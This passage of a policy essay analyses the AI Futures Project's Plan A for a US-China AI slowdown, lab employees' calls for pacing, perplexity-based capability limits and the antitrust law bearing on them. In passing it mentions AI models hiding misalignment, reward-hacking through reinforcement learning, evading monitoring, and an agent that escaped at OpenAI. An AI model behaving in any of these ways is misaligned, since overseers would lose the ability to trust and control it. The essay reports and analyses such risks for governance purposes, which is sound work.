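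The plan is much vaguer about how the governments would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The president calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

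The essay objects that this describes bargaining, and that governments sign agreements to get something better. Kokotajlo replies that the authors debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still think their loose version is a large improvement on the present. Even if so, the plan should at least specify what happens while the two leaders argue. In the 2031 example, research seems to continue until both governments ban it, so either government could keep a dangerous project going by refusing to agree. If new methods instead needed joint approval, they would stay on hold during any dispute.

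### The choices the plan depends on

The deal requires an American president who wants it, and the AI Futures Project gives reasons why a president might, but no evidence that one would. Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence might turn on the country that built it, or help whoever controls it to end American democracy, so the leading power has more reason for restraint than it had with nuclear weapons. But the project expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the project does not discuss how to overcome their opposition.

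The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the president's agreement is unlikely. It gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe.

The case that Beijing would agree is better developed. Plan A argues that China would share American fears about losing control of AI, and would prefer an enforced tie because it would be losing the race. The critical essay doubts that China will see itself as losing, since it leads in electricity, batteries and robots even though the United States leads in AI models. A rising power that does not expect to lose may not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

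Kokotajlo concedes that the argument is much weaker if China catches up, or if it does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He adds, correctly, that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, but both governments must want one at the same time. Some critics whom Mowshowitz quotes think China would accept equality with the United States but never a permanent second place, while Washington would insist on staying ahead. The plan favours China on this point because published research would help Chinese companies catch up, which makes the terms more attractive to Beijing but harder for Washington to accept.

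Kokotajlo cites the Second World War as a precedent. In the transcript published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he describes hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were when their countries fought Germany together despite deep distrust. The comparison helps explain how former enemies can cooperate, but is much less helpful on why they would start. Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, and neither ally had to restrain its own strongest weapon to fight back.

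The review *Plan A by AI 2040* prefers the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, and says it "wasn't hopelessly far from working". That seems too optimistic, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would not accept that, and it tested its own bomb three years later. China could make the same objection to any deal that begins with an American lead.

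Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. It would also partly meet the demand, made on Chinese state television, that American rules bind American companies. But the United States could not safely begin with research transparency, because Chinese developers could use whatever American companies published without accepting any limits.

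### What the authors expect without a deal

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028. He bases this on trends such as the growing length of programming tasks that AI can finish alone and the growth of AI companies' revenue. If progress then continues at full speed, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. If they keep control, he fears that one to three companies could take over most jobs and choose the AIs' values in private.

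The plan compares four alternatives. Under Plan B the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time, and under Plan C the leading developers use up their lead on safety work. Plan D is the race, and Plan S is a full shutdown. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that every path except a long slowdown or a shutdown leaves a few months at most to try out ways of aligning AI. Kokotajlo thinks that is far too short, partly because a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

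### A slowdown or a halt

The race example helps show which deal a government would find easier to accept. Suppose the United States has the long lead described in the section on chip controls. As in the section on the draft treaty, a halt is worth 1 to it because people lose the benefits of better AI. A slowdown keeps those benefits and is worth 4, but it carries 30% as much risk of catastrophe as a race. That is roughly the ratio between Kokotajlo's estimates of the risk, which are 15% under Plan A and above 50% in a race.

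| Risk of catastrophe in a race | United States races | Both slow down | Both halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 6% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10% | −2.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 50% | −46 | −11.6 | 1 |

At a 6% risk, the United States would prefer a slowdown to racing but would reject a halt, so a slowdown is easier to agree on when leaders are only moderately worried. Above about 10%, a lasting halt is better than a slowdown, and at 50%, close to Kokotajlo's own estimate, it is far better. If the AI Futures Project is right about the danger, its preference for a slowdown has to rest on the belief that a halt would not last. With these payoffs, a halt is worse than the slowdown only if it has more than about a 27% chance of collapsing into the same race.

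Plan A argues that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, perhaps at a more dangerous moment, and that the risk from secret projects would grow the longer it lasted. It says that anyone who expects a deal to be stable, and doubts that more capable AI would help with safety, should prefer Plan S. Its main example of a failed treaty is START. But START and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years, nearly three times as long as Plan A needs.

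Plan A also has a weakness that an early halt lacks. From 2035 both countries would have AI that is about two months from superintelligence, and they would have to resist using it for five years. Scher and colleagues would stop development much earlier, when a country that cheated would need longer to gain an advantage. A halt is also easier to inspect. Plan A's transparency supplement says inspectors could enforce a ban on large-scale research through declarations and physical visits, without seeing anyone's algorithms.

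Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen but doubts it would work. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks trying the plan might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether. The plan would make stopping fairly easy, because it starts with a stop and has the machinery for another.

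A slowdown therefore looks easier to agree on than a halt, because both governments would keep most of the benefits of AI. It may be harder to maintain, though, since they would have to negotiate again each time they raised the limit on AI development.

### If the deal collapses

Both countries would keep installing chips during the slowdown. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder". Kokotajlo expects that after some years the two countries could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so if the race restarted, it would be much faster than the one they had avoided.

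Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal ended, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia, leaving both countries roughly where they started.

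Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the host countries merely as convenient locations. He also argues that data centres built to be vulnerable invite sudden seizure, or destruction during a false alarm. The critical essay adds that a government might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for example, might do so if it thought the American economy depended on the chips more than its own did. These strong objections resemble those to deterrence by sabotage, although here both governments would have agreed to the arrangement in advance.

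Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and the monitoring and destruction are reliable. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* proposes a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms. This would leave less to destroy and be easier to enforce. It seems the better design if two governments ever negotiate seriously.

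### If AI progress stalls

Many critics reject the plan because they do not expect superintelligence soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes that he would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was an ordinary technology, and would lean towards it if he expected superintelligence by 2030. Since he is unsure, he suggests that both camps agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

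Mowshowitz supports serious work on the plan, though he agrees that carrying it out would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Some of the drawbacks would disappear, since a cap on capabilities has no effect on models that never reach it. But companies would still have given up their secrets, users would have lost open frontier models, and both governments would have inspectors in each other's data centres.

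A partial stall in AI progress would be worse for the plan than a complete one. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade, so he relies on expert-level AIs to do most of the work. If AI became good enough to be dangerous but remained poor at original research, the pause would have to last much longer than planned.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts Plan A's economic forecasts, which include growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33. The recommendations on inspections and research do not depend on such growth, but the citizen's dividend does, and Plan A relies on the dividend to make the loss of most jobs bearable.

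### Who would hold the power

Krier mainly objects that the plan gives governments tools for repression. He argues that its monitoring would catch a country breaking the deal but would not stop a government from abusing its new access. The AI Futures Project replies that an American president can already take control of an AI company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls. It argues that monitoring would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what only Washington can see today.

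This is a good answer about research secrets but a weaker one about users' privacy. Kokotajlo says data centres that serve customers would remain private. But according to the critical essay, the plan allows the equivalent of only 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide to run with a guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations, and up to 100 billion without one. The plan also has elaborate penalties for a country that leaves the deal but none for a government that reads its citizens' messages. Today, an official who wants those messages usually has to demand them from a company, which can fight the demand in court. Permanent monitoring equipment could remove that check.

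Kokotajlo has said that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban on open models. If so, the authors should probably at least allow far more private use. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip tracking, but that is the least intrusive part of the plan and not the essay's main concern about the plan.

The two governments would also have great power over everyone else. Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that receive data centres and a share of the wealth. One reader objected that the governments running such a plan would always benefit from dropping its protections for the public and keeping the control. Kokotajlo replied that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than a single dictator, and that a full halt is the only option that might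 concentrate power less. His comparison is fair if the alternative is a race, but it gives countries such as Canada or Mongolia little reason to trust the arrangement.

The plan's protection against concentrated power comes mostly from publishing research, which lets more companies reach the frontier. Larsen has said the plan could work without full transparency if companies published an edited version of their research. This would meet less resistance from companies and security officials, but it would also leave more of the knowledge with the governments and firms that already have it.

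### As the knowledge spreads

Publishing research helps secret projects as well as honest ones. Plan A would therefore try to slow the discovery of better algorithms, which can't be made secret again once they are known, and it counts the weaker commercial incentive to invent them as an advantage. It estimates that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

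That calculation depends heavily on how well the governments slow improvements in algorithms. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds a year, the rate used in the section on verification, then in less than four years the hidden chips could do what all the world's chips can do today. To get the decade that Plan A predicts, the governments would have to discourage a great deal of useful research, in universities as well as companies.

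Alexander accepts that the deal cannot last once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, because any country could hide that many computers, so he wants the two governments to get what they need from it within a few decades. Because the deal could also collapse politically, he sets a shorter limit of a decade or two. Both limits conflict with the promise that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is unsolved. Kokotajlo is not sure that a decade would be enough, so the two governments could reach 2040 with AIs they do not trust and an agreement that is becoming harder to enforce.

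## Agreement that starts with the companies

The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to fight a slowdown, yet in July 2026 more than 1,300 people who work at such companies asked the US government to prepare for one. Their request fits the idea that developers could agree on limits or warnings first and governments could adopt them later. Companies know their own models best and can act within weeks. Washington could also more easily offer Beijing a rule that American companies already follow. But nearly all the companies involved so far are American.

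### The employees' letter

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signers warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked Washington to back international work on the technical and political tools that pacing would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

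Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacked company to human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different fears sign. But the vagueness also means the signers have not agreed on what would justify using the tools.

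Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, and offered to help with work led by the US government. After the summer's incidents, according to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", though neither company adopted a formal pause.

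Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the idea to the United Nations Security Council in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

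### Limits that move

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, proposing that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

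They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had argued for it eight days earlier. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

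OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. Suppose the test is the line "return total / count", and two models give its four tokens the following made-up probabilities.

| Actual next token | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| total | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| / | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| count | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Loss** | **0.99** | **0.76** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.7** | **2.1** |

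The older model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. The losses match two that OpenAI has published. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If developers set the first limit at 0.70, the newer model in the example could improve only a little more, because raising its probability for "/" from 0.4 to 0.51 would take it past the limit. Its developer would then have to wait for an agreed milestone, such as a replacement for today's main monitoring method of reading the reasoning that models write before they answer.

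A limit on loss has one clear advantage over the compute ceilings in the draft treaty, which would gradually weaken as training methods improved. It applies however a developer reaches that loss, so developers could not evade it through more efficient pretraining.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

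The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and doesn't capture what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) shows how much loss can leave out by listing Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
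|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number by altering how they train a model or format the test. For example, a company might train a model on less code, which would make it look weaker on a test made of code. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, which can include cheating.

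A simpler problem with comparing companies is that their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose a second company has a model exactly as good as the newer one in the example, but it splits "count" into two tokens. The same total error is spread over five tokens instead of four, so the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.61. The second company would appear to have broken a limit of 0.70 even though its model is no better.

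Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix that, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable, because each company tests on its own private code. A common test would have to stay secret, since a model that had trained on it would score too well, so someone all the companies trusted would have to run it. It looks possible to find someone OpenAI and Anthropic both trust, but it would be much harder with OpenAI and DeepSeek.

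The most useful evidence on the first drawback comes from open-weight models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on its capability index since reasoning models appeared, so a cap might reduce that to about 7 points a year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies under a cap would also presumably put more effort into everything the cap did not cover.

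Half speed would still be a substantial slowdown. A cap would probably also restrain OpenAI more now than it would have a few years ago. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the published scores barely change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improve sharply. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what the letter's signers fear, but measuring it would require extensive access to a company's internal work.

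### Asking companies to police themselves

A limit on American companies alone would not directly restrict China. The closest thing to a company-led approach that includes China is a proposal Washington suggested before the September talks, under which AI companies in both countries would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI.

The information-sharing part makes sense because it would make both countries safer without requiring either to slow down. If a Chinese company noticed a criminal gang using its model to probe hospital networks, for example, it could describe the pattern to OpenAI, which could look for the same gang among its own users. Chinese developers would have less to report, though, because a company that publishes its model's weights cannot see what people do with their copies, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can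 watch for abuse.

Washington has also chosen self-policing at home. On 29 September, five days after Trump met Xi, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it promises internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Center for American Progress thinks self-policing is too weak after the summer's incidents. That seems right for loss of control, since the company with the dangerous model would also decide whether to stop.

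### What Chinese developers have promised and done

Companies in both countries have already made one agreement. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is very close to what Altman and Brockman now propose. But Zhipu and several Western signers missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their thresholds, and none of them was penalized.

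In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments written by an industry alliance with close ties to the state. They promised to test their models for weaknesses and be more open about their safety work, but did not specify a point at which they would stop. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research had endorsed stricter red lines at the Beijing scientists' dialogue in March 2024. No leading Chinese developer appears to have endorsed the 2026 letter or OpenAI's limits.

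Moonshot's actions in October 2026 are more informative than any of these promises. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot accepted a weaker product on that measure without any agreement, and it chose a precaution that suits open weights. Users can easily train a model to stop refusing requests, but adding knowledge it never had takes more work. Still, the previous model scored 33%, so the new one is far better at hacking than its predecessor and only slightly worse than it could have been.

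Open release would make a perplexity limit easier to check but harder for China to accept. Anyone can measure the loss of a published base model on any text, as Ivanov did, so outsiders could check many Chinese models more easily than American ones, but only after release, when it is too late to stop anything. The link between limits and monitoring is a bigger obstacle. If a developer may pass a limit only once people can monitor the model, nobody could ever publish the weights of a model beyond it. Beijing would see this as a rule that American companies had designed around their own way of doing business.

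Chinese companies also have much less freedom to make such a deal. They need the state's approval to offer models to the public, and Beijing has treated American calls for a slowdown as hostile. A Chinese company would take a serious political risk by joining an American-led limit without permission, so the decision would really be the government's. Starting with the companies therefore works poorly in China. Once the government had decided, though, it could probably make Chinese developers comply faster than Washington could make American ones.

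### Antitrust law

American antitrust law may prevent even the first step. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break it, and a promise not to build better models looks a lot like such an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned "antitrust issues" when he signed the employees' letter.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks weak on that evidence, because plaintiffs must show an actual agreement, and American law strongly protects people who ask the government to act. But if the companies adopted Pachocki's "common limits", future plaintiffs could cite those limits as evidence of an agreement.

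Safety might not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such arguments. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay their introduction, and the companies settled without admitting it.

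Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Companies could start sharing information about cyber threats now, since federal regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A joint limit on capabilities would carry far more antitrust risk, so it may need a waiver.

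In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can issue guidance quickly and revise it as the technology changes. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. Its answer would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing, which is the best argument for a narrow exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises, and this defence might cover a capability limit. Neither approach would protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe or China.

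If the government imposed the limit, most of the problem would disappear, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing with one another. This is one reason to prefer the letter's approach, which starts with Washington, to a private pact.

### Distillation

Companies that accuse each other of theft will find it hard to exchange warnings. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, White House officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September the US government issued a formal security warning about the practice. Anthropic called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, and distinguished this from a ban on open-weight models. The US government reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but had not done so by September, after American technology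 companies objected. It also exempted those Chinese models from the secret licensing system that it applies to American ones.

Distillation also weakens a perplexity limit, because it can make a model more capable without much improvement in its pretraining loss. A developer could therefore catch up while staying within the limit. But if American companies held back their best models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, although they could still improve models by their own methods.

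### Who would gain from a limit

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. Roytburg observes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic recommend. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

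The suspicion applies more to audits and licences than to a common capability limit. If the leader has a loss of 0.72 and its rival 0.78, a limit of 0.70 stops the leader first and gives the rival time to catch up. A uniform limit should therefore appeal to Chinese developers. A leader could, however, gain an advantage from the milestone. If OpenAI and Anthropic decided what counts as adequate monitoring, they would probably be the first to pass their own test and move on.

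Some companies would stay out. Several of Meta's senior scientists signed the letter, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that on the day the letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was arguing for spreading powerful AI widely. One determined outsider could undo the restraint of everyone else. Even among members, full compliance becomes less likely as the group grows. If each of six companies has a 90% chance of keeping to a limit for a year, and their choices are independent, the chance that all six do is about 53%. Adding four Chinese companies with the same odds lowers it to 35%. The real choices would not be independent, since one company's departure would give the others a reason to follow.

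Altman's account suggests that companies can hold back more than they often claim. He told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, and in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped. But OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost", which a company can bear more easily for a few weeks than for the years a hard safety problem might take to solve.

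### When governments have followed

Governments have sometimes adopted limits first proposed by the people developing a technology. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists widely observed the halt, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that influenced those of other countries. The agency paid for much of the research and could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules. No funder has comparable power over OpenAI, let alone over both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

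The chemicals that damage the ozone layer are a closer commercial comparison. In 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the main American industry group and DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the idea of an international limit, partly because they feared that the US government would otherwise regulate American producers alone. The protocol then restricted trade with countries that stayed out, a penalty the companies could not have imposed themselves.

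AI companies face a similar threat of rules at home. In August, Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give its voluntary accord legal force. But the accord covers controls and audits, so even if it became binding, Washington would have no limit on capabilities to offer Beijing.
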